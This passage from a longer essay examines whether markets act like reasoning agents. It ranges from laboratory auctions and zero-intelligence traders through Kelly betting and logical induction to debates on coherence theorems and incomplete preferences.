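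In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), Buchanan criticizes his fellow admirers of markets for saying that the results look like the work of an all-knowing mind. That comparison suggests that the right allocation exists before anybody trades, and that the market is just a good way to find it. Buchanan thinks people discover what they will choose by choosing, rather than bringing finished utility functions to the market. He sees any utility function that fits their choices as a description we make afterwards. If so, no designer, however well informed, could work out the market's result in advance.

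If Buchanan is right, Hayek was wrong to say that a single mind might conceivably have found the market's solution. The unanimity committee would also have a problem, since its members need preferences before they can veto anything. But Buchanan's conclusion seems too strong. A choice can surprise the person who makes it and still be predictable to someone else, and his only argument against this is that it would rule out free will. He has a better case for the weaker claim that traders' utility functions are idealizations, just as a market's would be.

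### Institutions that do the reasoning

If nobody in a market sees the whole, we need to explain why the results are often so orderly. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn proposed an explanation in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). They argue that theories of rational choice work best where people have the least freedom to choose. Such theories describe firms in a competitive market better than shoppers, because a firm that keeps losing money closes, whatever its managers were thinking. The theory succeeds by describing the interests a firm's situation gives it, and it may be quite wrong about the managers' psychology.

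The philosopher Andy Clark took up this idea in "Minds and Markets", a chapter of his book *Being There* (1997). Clark argues that people do much of their thinking with the help of their surroundings, as when they use pen and paper for long multiplication, and he treats institutions as surroundings of this kind. With the right rules and enough competition, simple participants can produce results that look highly rational, because much of the reasoning is built into the institution. Where the institution constrains people less, their individual psychology should matter more.

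This is the distributed-cognition reading of markets, and it fits Hayek's view of prices well. But it doesn't give the market aims, just as working out an answer on paper doesn't give the paper aims. It suggests an experiment that keeps a market's rules but replaces its traders with much simpler ones.

### Traders who bid at random

Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* presents laboratory markets as a way to study Hayek's question. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit of a good is worth to them and each seller what a unit costs. A buyer gains the value minus the price, and a seller gains the price minus the cost. The surplus is the sum of these gains, and a market's efficiency is the share of the largest possible surplus that its traders obtain.

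In 1948 Edward Chamberlin had buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in pairs. Prices were volatile, and the traders missed part of the surplus. In 1962 Vernon Smith instead used a continuous double auction. Anyone could announce a bid or an asking price at any time, everyone saw the announcements, and a trade took place when a bid met an asking price. Prices quickly approached the level at which supply equals demand, and the traders achieved close to the surplus that theory predicts for that price, although each knew only their own value or cost.

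Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in such auctions with programs that made random bids and offers. They ran some markets without restrictions and others with what they called a budget constraint, which kept buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking less than their cost. The constraint alone raised efficiency close to 100%, about the level human traders reached, whereas the unconstrained programs lost part of the surplus.

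A hypothetical example shows why so little is needed. Four buyers value one unit each at $10, $8, $6 and $1, and four sellers can supply one unit each at a cost of $2, $4, $7 and $11. They trade until no further trade is acceptable.

| Traders | Who trades | Surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | The $10 and $8 buyers, the $2 and $4 sellers | $12 | 100% |
| Traders who refuse losses, at worst | Everyone except the $1 buyer and the $11 seller | $11 | 92% |
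| Traders who accept anything | Everyone | $1 | 8% |

Trades involving the $1 buyer or the $11 seller would cause most of the lost surplus, but neither can find a partner if everyone refuses to trade at a loss. The other traders can pair up in many ways, each of which loses at most a dollar of surplus. The gap between constrained and unconstrained traders depends on the values and costs, and it is unusually wide in this example.

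Prices don't affect this calculation, because they only divide the surplus between buyer and seller. Supply equals demand at any price between $6 and $7, but the $10 buyer and the $2 seller could trade at $2.50 or $9.50 without changing the table. So high efficiency isn't evidence that prices have settled. Gjerstad and Shachat find that they didn't settle in the random programs' markets. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained programs and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74, about the same as for people, for programs that used past trades to estimate which offers others would accept and then chose the offer with the highest expected gain.

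Gjerstad and Shachat also reject Gode and Sunder's explanation of the high efficiency. Gode and Sunder counted the constraint as part of the market's discipline. But a market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, not from paying $12 for something worth $10 to her, because the organizers don't know how much she values it. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint describes the traders, who make only trades that leave them at least as well off.

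This is the same veto that members of a unanimity committee have. Gjerstad and Shachat go too far if they mean that the programs seek profit, since a program with a value of $10 is as likely to bid $9.90 as $0.10. But they are right that the auction's rules are not enough on their own. Clark's reading holds up fairly well if we add that even the simplest participants must be able to tell when a trade would hurt them.

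In 1997, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found that the random programs' average price comes close to the equilibrium price only when supply and demand have roughly symmetrical shapes. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of $1 and five buyers each have a value of $3. The sellers should undercut one another until the price is near $1, but random programs will trade anywhere from $1 to $3. Efficiency is still 100%, because any five trades produce the full surplus of $10. Cliff and Bruten gave their own programs a simple rule for adjusting their target profit margins in response to market activity, and prices then converged.

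Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence while others don't. Efficient allocation seems to need very little intelligence, and stable prices need more. This difference matters for Hayek because, in his account, prices carry the news about tin to the people who use it. Gode and Sunder's programs ignore prices, so their success can't show that prices spread knowledge. Smith's human traders are better evidence, since they responded to the bids and trades they saw.

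### Whose aims the laboratory measures

Gode and Sunder drew a larger conclusion from their programs. In the summary of *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, they suggest that the invisible hand can create "aggregate rationality" even out of individual irrationality. If so, some markets might maximize something even though none of their traders do.

In one sense a laboratory market maximizes a utility function, but the experimenters supplied that function. Gjerstad and Shachat show that assigning values and costs is equivalent to giving each trader a utility function that adds their money to the value of the goods they hold. As long as nobody runs out of money, giving any trader an extra dollar doesn't change how many units anyone buys. This is the version of Gorman's condition for a representative agent in which everyone spends additional income on the same good,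 in this case money itself. The laboratory market therefore has a utility function over totals, and the traders maximize it by maximizing surplus.

Household spending data show that most markets don't meet this condition. If the experimenter gave the traders the tastes of Alice, Bob and Carol instead, what a dollar was spent on would depend on who had it, and we could no longer rank the possible results by surplus in dollars. Leaving everything with Carol would be efficient, and so would dividing it between Alice and Bob. From near-perfect efficiency in the laboratory, we can therefore infer that traders find most of the available gains from trade, but not which efficient result a market prefers, or whether it prefers any.

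### When prices combine what traders know

Smith's buyers knew exactly what a unit was worth to them. Traders in a financial market also have different information about what an asset will pay. In 1988, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested whether prices can combine this information. In their experiments, one of three possible states determined what the asset paid. They told some traders that one of the two wrong states had not occurred, and told the rest that the other wrong state had not occurred. No trader knew the true state, but together they had enough information to identify it.

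Combining the clues is hard. In a constructed example, an asset pays $1 in a bad year, $2 in a fair year and $6 in a good year, and all three are equally likely. The year is in fact fair. Traders who know that the year isn't bad expect $4 on average, and traders who know that it isn't good expect $1.50. If each trader relies only on their own clue, the first group will buy from the second at $3, although the asset will pay only $2. To avoid overpaying, a buyer has to infer from how many people want to sell at $3 that the sellers know the year isn't good.

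That reasoning works if the asset pays everyone the same amount. In one set of Plott and Sunder's markets, it paid different traders different amounts, so an eager seller might have known something or might just have had less use for the asset. Prices in these markets failed to combine the traders' information. They combined it much better when the asset paid all traders the same amount.

They also did better when Plott and Sunder replaced the single asset with three, each of which paid out in only one state. In the example, anyone who knows that the year isn't bad will sell the bad-year contract at any price above zero, and anyone who knows that it isn't good will do the same with the good-year contract. Both prices fall, and everyone can see that the fair-year contract is the one that will pay. Markets with such a contract for every state are called complete, and if each contract pays $1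 to whoever holds it, its price can serve as a probability.

Brice Corgnet and colleagues later repeated the two successful designs and did not find the same strong support. They concluded that markets' ability to combine information is fragile. The experiments therefore support a weaker version of Hayek's claim. People who follow prices can act on knowledge they don't have, but how well this works depends on which contracts exist and whether traders can tell other people's knowledge apart from their wants.

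### Why prices can't reveal everything

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a further problem for even an ideal market in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose it costs $10,000 to survey how much ore a tin mine contains. If share prices instantly revealed everything that any trader knew, anyone could learn the result for free by looking at the price. Whoever paid for the survey would be $10,000 worse off than everyone else, so nobody would pay. But then the price would contain no information about the ore, and the first person to survey the mine could make a large profit by trading on the result, so neither situation can last.

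Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices can reveal only part of what informed traders know. In their model, the supply of the asset varies at random, so other traders can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or low supply. This uncertainty lets informed traders profit from their knowledge. More people pay to become informed until the advantage just covers the cost.

In Hayek's example, users of tin don't need to know why its price has risen. But a speculator deciding whether to store tin does, because a strike at a mine may end within weeks while a new industrial use may last for years. Hayek admired the simplicity of prices, but because a price leaves out the cause of a change, people can profit by finding it out. He knew that such people existed, and he defended the arbitrageur who lives off local differences in price. He also said that adjustments to new facts are probably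 never perfect. Grossman and Stiglitz's objection refutes the idea that prices contain everything anybody knows, but it is less damaging to Hayek, who needed only that prices lead people in the right direction.

The objection does affect the comparison between a market and a mind. Traders will investigate the mine only if they expect the results to be worth more to them than the survey costs. The knowledge reflected in a market's prices therefore depends on what its traders want, even if the market itself has no aims.

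## Markets that form beliefs, from Kelly betting to logical induction

A market's prices can serve as probabilities, but a good reasoner also has to revise its probabilities when evidence arrives. A market can do this even if none of its traders ever changes their mind, because traders who predict well become richer and so have more influence on later prices. In one special case, the prices change exactly according to Bayes' rule.

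### Traders who follow Kelly's rule

Someone who keeps betting at favorable odds has to decide how much to stake each time. Staking everything maximizes the expected profit on each bet, but a single loss means ruin. In 1956 John Kelly proposed staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth after the bet. Over a long series of bets, someone who follows this rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone with the same beliefs who doesn't.

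Suppose a trader thinks an event has probability *p*, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs *m*. If *p* is higher than *m*, Kelly's rule is to spend a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth on the contract. If *p* is lower, the rule is to stake a fraction (*m* − *p*)/*m* of their wealth on the event not happening.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that when everyone in a market follows the Kelly rule, the price at which the bets balance is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If two traders with $60 each give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the price is 0.6. The first trader spends half of her money, $30, on 50 contracts. The second sells her those contracts, risking 40 cents on each, or $20 in total, a third of his money.

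| | First trader's wealth | Second trader's wealth | Price of the next contract of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | $60 | $60 | 0.60 |
| If it happens | $80 | $40 | 0.67 |
| If it doesn't happen | $30 | $90 | 0.50 |

If the event happens, the first trader ends up with 2/3 of the wealth and the second with 1/3. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose an observer knows only that one of the traders has the right probability, and initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. After seeing the event, the observer would think the first trader was right with probability 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3. In general, a trader's new share of the wealth is their old share multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the market's price for it. Critch's robot had to calculate these changes in weight, but in the market the payouts produce them.

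The bet that took Alice from 10% of the pepper market's wealth to 90% follows the same rule. The price was 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and winning multiplied her share by 0.81/0.09 = 9. That bet left the market without a utility function over total goods, so a market can lack one even when its prices follow Bayes' rule.

### How good the prices are

To score a series of forecasts, we can add up ln(1/*q*) over all rounds, where *q* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This is called log loss, and lower scores are better. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if a trader starts with a share *w* of the wealth, then

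market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + ln(1/*w*).

After any number of rounds, the trader's share of the wealth is *w* times e raised to the power of the market's loss minus the trader's loss. A share can't exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives the bound.

With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is what a forecaster loses in a single round by giving 1% probability to something that happens. The bound holds for any number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

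But it compares the market with its best trader, who may not be good. Suppose the event in our example really happens 60% of the time, and the two traders never change their beliefs. The first price, 0.6, is right. Over many rounds, however, a forecast of 0.4 has a slightly lower log loss than a forecast of 0.8, so the trader who forecasts 0.4 ends up with nearly all the wealth and the price moves to about 0.4. A Bayesian who considered only these two hypotheses would make the same mistake.

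A more varied set of traders mostly avoids this problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal initial wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. When the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest traders were those with beliefs near 2/3. The whole distribution of wealth matched the one a Bayesian would have calculated after starting with no opinion about the probability.

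### Traders who bet in other ways

Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, usually because they find the full amount too risky. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as following the full rule with a belief between one's own and the market price. If the first trader had staked half as much at a price of 0.6, she would have bet like someone whose belief was 0.7. In a simulation where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price never settled. It tracked the frequency of past events, with each event counting for 4% less after every round.

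Bettors have good reason to defer to the crowd. In the online forecasting contest ProbabilitySports, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But if everyone deferred completely, nobody would bet, and the price would reflect none of their knowledge. Grossman and Stiglitz found the same difficulty with traders who must pay for information.

If traders have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their willingness to risk a given sum doesn't depend on their wealth, the price is a weighted geometric average of their beliefs. Winning doesn't lead such traders to bet more, so it gives them no extra influence on later prices, and the market learns only if the traders themselves do.

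Kelly bettors eventually dominate anyone who bets differently and forecasts no better than they do. They may also take money from better forecasters who bet badly. The first loss ruins anyone who stakes everything on every bet, and their forecasts, however good, then no longer affect the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore suggest that prediction markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

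### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about facts that calculation alone could settle. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic then imply this, and by the laws of probability, a conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises that imply it. So a perfect Bayesian who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit.

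*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea of treating prices as beliefs to mathematical statements. In this theory, a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable rule that gives every statement a price between 0 and 1 each day.

The facts come from a "deductive process", which outputs a finite list of statements each day. Each list includes everything on the previous day's list. For example, the list for day *n* could contain all theorems of arithmetic that have a proof of at most *n* characters. Good prices should be high for provable statements even before they appear on the list.

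Traders in logical induction are simple strategies that need not have beliefs or utility functions. A trader's order for day *n* specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. The time needed to write the order can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which excludes traders that find every answer by brute force.

The number of shares a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A share in it is then worth $1 if it sells for less than 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every possible price. A trader who switches continuously must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can set its price there. As such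 statements come up day after day, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents.

### What counts as exploitation

Many mathematical statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so traders can't always wait for a payout. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every "plausible" world. A world labels every statement true or false. It is plausible on a given day if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and labels everything on that day's list of proven statements true.

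A trader exploits the market if two things hold across all days and all worlds plausible on those days:

1. The trader's net worth never falls below some fixed amount.
2. There is no upper limit on the trader's net worth.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Under this definition, arbitrage counts as a profit even if the shares never pay out. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If a proof then appears that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither statement is ever proven.

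Suppose the market prices a statement at 0.6 and its negation at 0.5. Exactly one is true in every plausible world, so an outsider can make a sure ten cents by selling a share of each, as with the contracts on rain and dry weather. This doesn't yet count as exploitation, which requires a profit that grows without limit.

A simple trader shows how much mispricing the definition allows. If the two prices add up to 1 + *e*, it sells *e* shares of each statement, receives *e* × (1 + *e*) and owes *e*, for a profit of *e*². If they add up to 1 − *e*, it buys *e* shares of each and makes the same profit. At prices of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, it sells a tenth of a share of each and makes one cent. The trader never loses money, so it exploits the market unless the sum of *e*² over all days is finite. The sum of the two prices in a logical inductor can therefore differ from 1 by 0.1 or more on only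 finitely many days.

The market could still have a million such days, which would earn this trader $10,000. If the error then disappeared for good, the market could still be a logical inductor. So logical inductors are exploitable in the sense used for Ada and Ben, since they are open to sure losses, but each efficient trader who risks a limited amount can take only a limited amount from them.

### Incoherent today, coherent in the limit

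A logical inductor's prices on any particular day can be as bad as we like. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that setting every price to zero on day 23 would not change whether a market is a logical inductor. Traders can make only a finite profit from this, and the definition allows finite profits.

Traders can keep profiting from an error that recurs. If the price of a statement rose above 60 cents and fell below 50 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must settle towards a limit. The limiting price of a theorem must be $1, because otherwise a trader could wait for the proof and then buy an underpriced share every day. For similar reasons, the limiting price of a disproven statement is $0, and if two statements can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of theirs. The limiting prices therefore meet the conditions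 for a coherent set of probabilities.

A reasoner who waited for proofs could also get every theorem right in the limit. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 whatever number we give it, but nobody can prove this in general. We can prove it for any single input by running the program, though that may take centuries. A share for the *n*th input pays $1 if the output is 0, 1 or 2. If its price on day *n* kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish and make more than ten cents. So these prices must approach $1, and they do so long before the program finishes. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches ten cents.

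The theory doesn't specify when any of this happens, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, also notes that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve. The theory describes what a reasoner must eventually get right, and we can learn little from it about how good the prices are today.

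### How to construct the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three procedures.

The first is a market maker, which protects the market against a single trader whose order it can read in advance. The market maker can adjust prices by raising the price of everything the trader wants to buy and lowering the price of everything the trader wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's order changes continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. A computer can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, or at most $1 in total.

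The second procedure, the budgeter, takes a trader and a budget, such as $5, and scales down the trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than $5 in any plausible world. If the trader would never have lost that much, the budgeter changes nothing.

The third procedure, the trading firm, combines all efficient traders into one. It lists them, makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, and so on, and adds up the copies' weighted orders. The copy of the *k*th trader with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total.

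The market maker then sets prices that keep the trading firm's profits below $1. If some trader could exploit these prices, one of that trader's copies would make unlimited profits. The other copies could lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's profits would be unlimited too. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader can exploit the prices.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that this market assumes its theory of mathematics and so gives no reason to trust one set of axioms over another. They think the reason should be that good theories make money. They also object that the market leaves out the connection between a claim about a particular number and the claim that such a number exists.

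Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to trade a different kind of asset. The owner of a share in "some number has this property" may exchange it for a share in "at least one number on this list has it", for any finite list the owner chooses. For "every number has this property", the opponent chooses the list, and the owner has to accept a share in "every number on this list has it". After enough exchanges, the owner holds a share in a claim that we can check by calculation. The price then measures how much traders would pay to play this game, which is not always the same as how likely they think the statement is. The paper proves that this difference is hard to avoid, because for sufficiently complex statements no computable rule can value every share so that its value approaches $1 if the statement is true and $0 if it is false.

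### Whether every logical inductor is a market

The construction shows that a certain simulated market is a logical inductor. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, Wentworth argues for the converse, that for any logical inductor, some market of traders can reproduce its prices. He compares this to what decision theorists want from a coherence theorem, since they find it useful to know that expected utility maximizers have good properties but would rather know that anything with those properties acts like an expected utility maximizer.

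His proof starts with one trader, T, and a series of prices that T can't exploit. He adds a second trader, M, who always takes the other side of T's trades. If T buys three shares, M sells three, so supply equals demand at the given prices.

This works for any prices, so the proof also has to use the fact that the prices are inexploitable, which it does through M's budget. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents for 20 days and $1 from then on, and T buys a share every day. T gains $10 and M loses $10, so M can keep trading if it starts with a little more than $10. If the price stayed at 50 cents forever, T's gains would have no limit and M would run out of money. In general, M loses whatever T gains, and T's gains are bounded because T can't exploit the prices.

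To include every efficient trader, Wentworth lets M balance the sum of all their trades. He says this works as long as their total budget is finite, but that isn't quite enough, since each trader's gains could be finite while the sum of those gains was infinite. We can repair the proof by choosing budgets that shrink fast enough to keep that sum finite.

A commenter noticed that Wentworth's market has a trader on each side of every deal, whereas the trading firm in *Logical Induction* faces only a market maker who sets prices. The commenter suggested that the two markets are equivalent because the firm already contains the opposite of every efficient trader, since that opposite is also efficient. But the firm gives a trader and its opposite different weights, so their trades generally don't cancel.

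Wentworth acknowledges that simulating a market isn't the only way to build a logical inductor. The proof is even weaker evidence about mechanism than this suggests, because M takes the other side of T's trades at every price. Supply would therefore equal demand at any prices, and nothing in the market leads to the ones we wanted. We could have M also buy when a price is too low and sell when it is too high, but then M would already need to know the right prices. The theorem therefore gives us a way to describe a logical inductor, but no reason to expect traders inside it.

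Wentworth takes the result as further support for modeling agents as markets of subagents, as in *Why Subagents?*. I think this goes too far. The members of a unanimity committee have preferences, while the traders in this proof are only rules for buying and selling. Prices that give a conjecture a 70% chance of being true would be equally useful to someone who hoped it was true and someone who hoped it was false.

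### Traders who know only part of the story

Each Kelly bettor needs a probability for every event in the market, but traders in logical induction can ignore most statements. This lets a market use models that describe only part of the world.

Suppose that in an endless sequence of ones and zeros, every second digit is a one and the others follow no describable pattern. A Bayesian normally needs hypotheses that assign a probability to every digit, and all of these may be wrong. A trader who knows only about every second digit can bet on those and ignore the rest. If the price of a one in those positions stayed well below $1, this trader would make unlimited profits, so inexploitable prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

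A more abstract version of logical induction replaces mathematical statements with almost any set of possible outcomes, including sequences of real numbers, and ignores limits on computing power. It has counterparts to the market maker, budgeter and trading firm.

An incomplete model is like the opinion of Elga's bettor, who had only a range of probabilities for rain. The market still sets one definite price for everything, even when the traders' opinions have gaps, but a price that no trader has reason to dispute may be arbitrary.

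### From beliefs to actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report a problem with turning a logical inductor into an agent by using its prices as probabilities and choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The method fails, they write, because the agent must also judge options it doesn't take. If the agent never takes an option, traders never find out what reward the option would have brought, and nobody loses money on a bad estimate. The agent could fix this by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer don't think rationality should require that.

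Another approach is to let traders bid for control. In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a system called the Hayek machine, in which many small programs compete in an auction for the right to make the next move. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its move, and collects any resulting reward plus the next winner's bid. Suppose solving a puzzle takes three moves and earns $10. A program that can make the last move might bid $9, so a program that can set up that move might bid $8. The program that makes the first move then receives $8 and needs no information about how the puzzle ends, much as the users of tin in Hayek's example respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. Baum's system learned to solve block-stacking puzzles.

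Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also use an auction, but they start from a definition of rationality. Their agent faces an endless series of choices and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward, and it makes its own estimate of the reward as well. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

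1. In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the rewards must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

They construct such an agent by giving each hypothesis some wealth and letting it bid the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.6 loses 0.3 each time it wins the bidding, and soon can't afford to bid. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so that a good one can recover from bad luck. In round *n*, for example, hypothesis *i* could get 1/(*n* × *i*²). The total allowance per round then shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis eventually receives enough for another test.

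Suppose the agent can choose between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, 0 or 1. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to take the sure payment when the payment is above 0.5 and the bet when it is below. Under ordinary decision theory, we can conclude only that the agent should calculate the digit.

The theory also handles decisions where an option's payoff depends on the agent's own program. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew everything would know which option it chooses and therefore prefer the one it doesn't choose, which is a contradiction. The agent in the auction gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first almost every time.

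Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option can be efficiently shown to pay at least a certain amount in each round, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. They interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. It also means the agent stops passing up sure gains, at least when a single choice can secure them. The protection holds only in the long run, and only for the current round's reward, because the agent ignores how its choice affects later rounds. Baum's programs, by contrast, could profit from setting up a later reward.

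The designers of this auction gave it something like a goal, as the experimenters did in the laboratory markets. Every hypothesis earns the same kind of reward, so the auction never has to resolve a conflict between different goals. Alice and Bob have no such common reward, and an auction between them would favor whoever had more to spend.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of these agents playing against each other can learn to reach almost any outcome in which each does better than it could guarantee on its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, even though each agent cares only about the current round. Traders of this kind could therefore learn to give up their vetoes, as Soares hopes, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will.

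## Whether avoiding sure losses requires complete preferences

Coherence theorems are the main reason for expecting an efficient market to have a utility function. Thornley (2023) argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. He defines a coherence theorem as a proof that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan that is worse than another available plan by the agent's own preferences. He examined the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite and found that none proves this.

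| Theorem | What it shows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | Assumes completeness and doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results, with probabilities that need not be given in advance | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the laws of probability expose an agent to sure losses | Concerns beliefs, not preferences |
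| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Concerns beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

One commenter answered with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from state A to state B, and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it excludes only cycles. The commenter also admitted that the theorem assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every move has no preference gaps.

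Much of the argument was about the word "coherence". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still uses the word in its older sense, presenting von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem. But Thornley is right on the point that matters for markets. As a pair, Ada and Ben have transitive preferences with gaps, so none of these theorems implies that they have a utility function, and only an argument against the gaps themselves could show that they do.

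Gustafsson's book on money pumps contains an argument that avoiding sure losses requires complete preferences. His arguments for the other axioms depend on it, because they have completeness as a premise.

### Two money pumps for completeness

Suppose one diner has the same preferences as John and David as a pair. The diner prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of these. Someone offers swaps in a fixed order that the diner knows in advance.

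In the single-souring pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the diner starts with pepperoni. The diner can swap it for anchovy, and then swap the anchovy for mushroom. Neither swap goes against the diner's preferences, but a diner who makes both has exchanged pepperoni for mushroom, a sure loss.

The single-sweetening pump runs in the opposite direction. The diner starts with mushroom, can swap it for anchovy, and can then swap anchovy for pepperoni. A diner who refuses the first swap keeps mushroom and passes up a sure gain.

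Both money pumps are weaker than the dean's. The dean's candidate preferred each new contract to the old one, and so had a reason to take every step. The diner just has no reason to refuse the steps that lead to a bad result. Decision theorists call pumps like the diner's non-forcing.

Under Wentworth's veto rule, the diner swaps only for a pizza they prefer to the one they have. This protects them from the souring pump, because they never give up pepperoni for anchovy. But the rule fails in the sweetening pump, where the diner can get from mushroom to pepperoni only by first accepting anchovy. They refuse that swap and are left with mushroom.

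### The Caprice Rule

Thornley proposed a rule that avoids both pumps. The agent should not make a series of trades if another available series has a result at least as good on every one of the agent's rankings and better on at least one. It may choose freely among the remaining series. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for people with several probability functions.

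| How the diner decides | Possible results of the souring pump | Possible results of the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Makes or refuses any swap between unranked pizzas | Pepperoni, anchovy or mushroom | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni |
| Veto rule | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Caprice Rule | Pepperoni or anchovy | Anchovy or pepperoni |

Elga's bettor can use the rule too. Taking both bets pays $5 more than refusing both, whether or not it rains, so the rule excludes refusing both. It still allows the bettor to take only one.

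The rule never makes the diner act against a preference, provided that the diner has transitive preferences and knows which offers are coming. Suppose the diner has given up pepperoni for anchovy and can now have mushroom. The rule excludes mushroom, which goes against a preference only if the diner prefers mushroom to anchovy. But the diner prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so they would then also prefer pepperoni to anchovy. Both results of giving up the pepperoni would be worse than keeping it, so a diner who looked ahead would have kept it.

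An agent that follows the rule can also behave in ways that don't fit a utility function. It might swap a legal career for a musical one, swap back, and then turn down a slightly improved musical career. If we infer the agent's preferences from its swaps, they suggest that it is indifferent between the two careers, but an indifferent agent would have taken the improvement.

### Petersen's result

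In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that a similar rule works in a much wider range of decisions. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic, which is a stricter standard, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to.

His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. At each step, the agent first drops any available plan that is worse than another available plan, or exactly as good as one it has dropped. It then drops any plan that is worse than one it could have chosen earlier. In the souring pump, only the second part excludes the final swap from anchovy to mushroom, because pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, was available earlier but no longer is.

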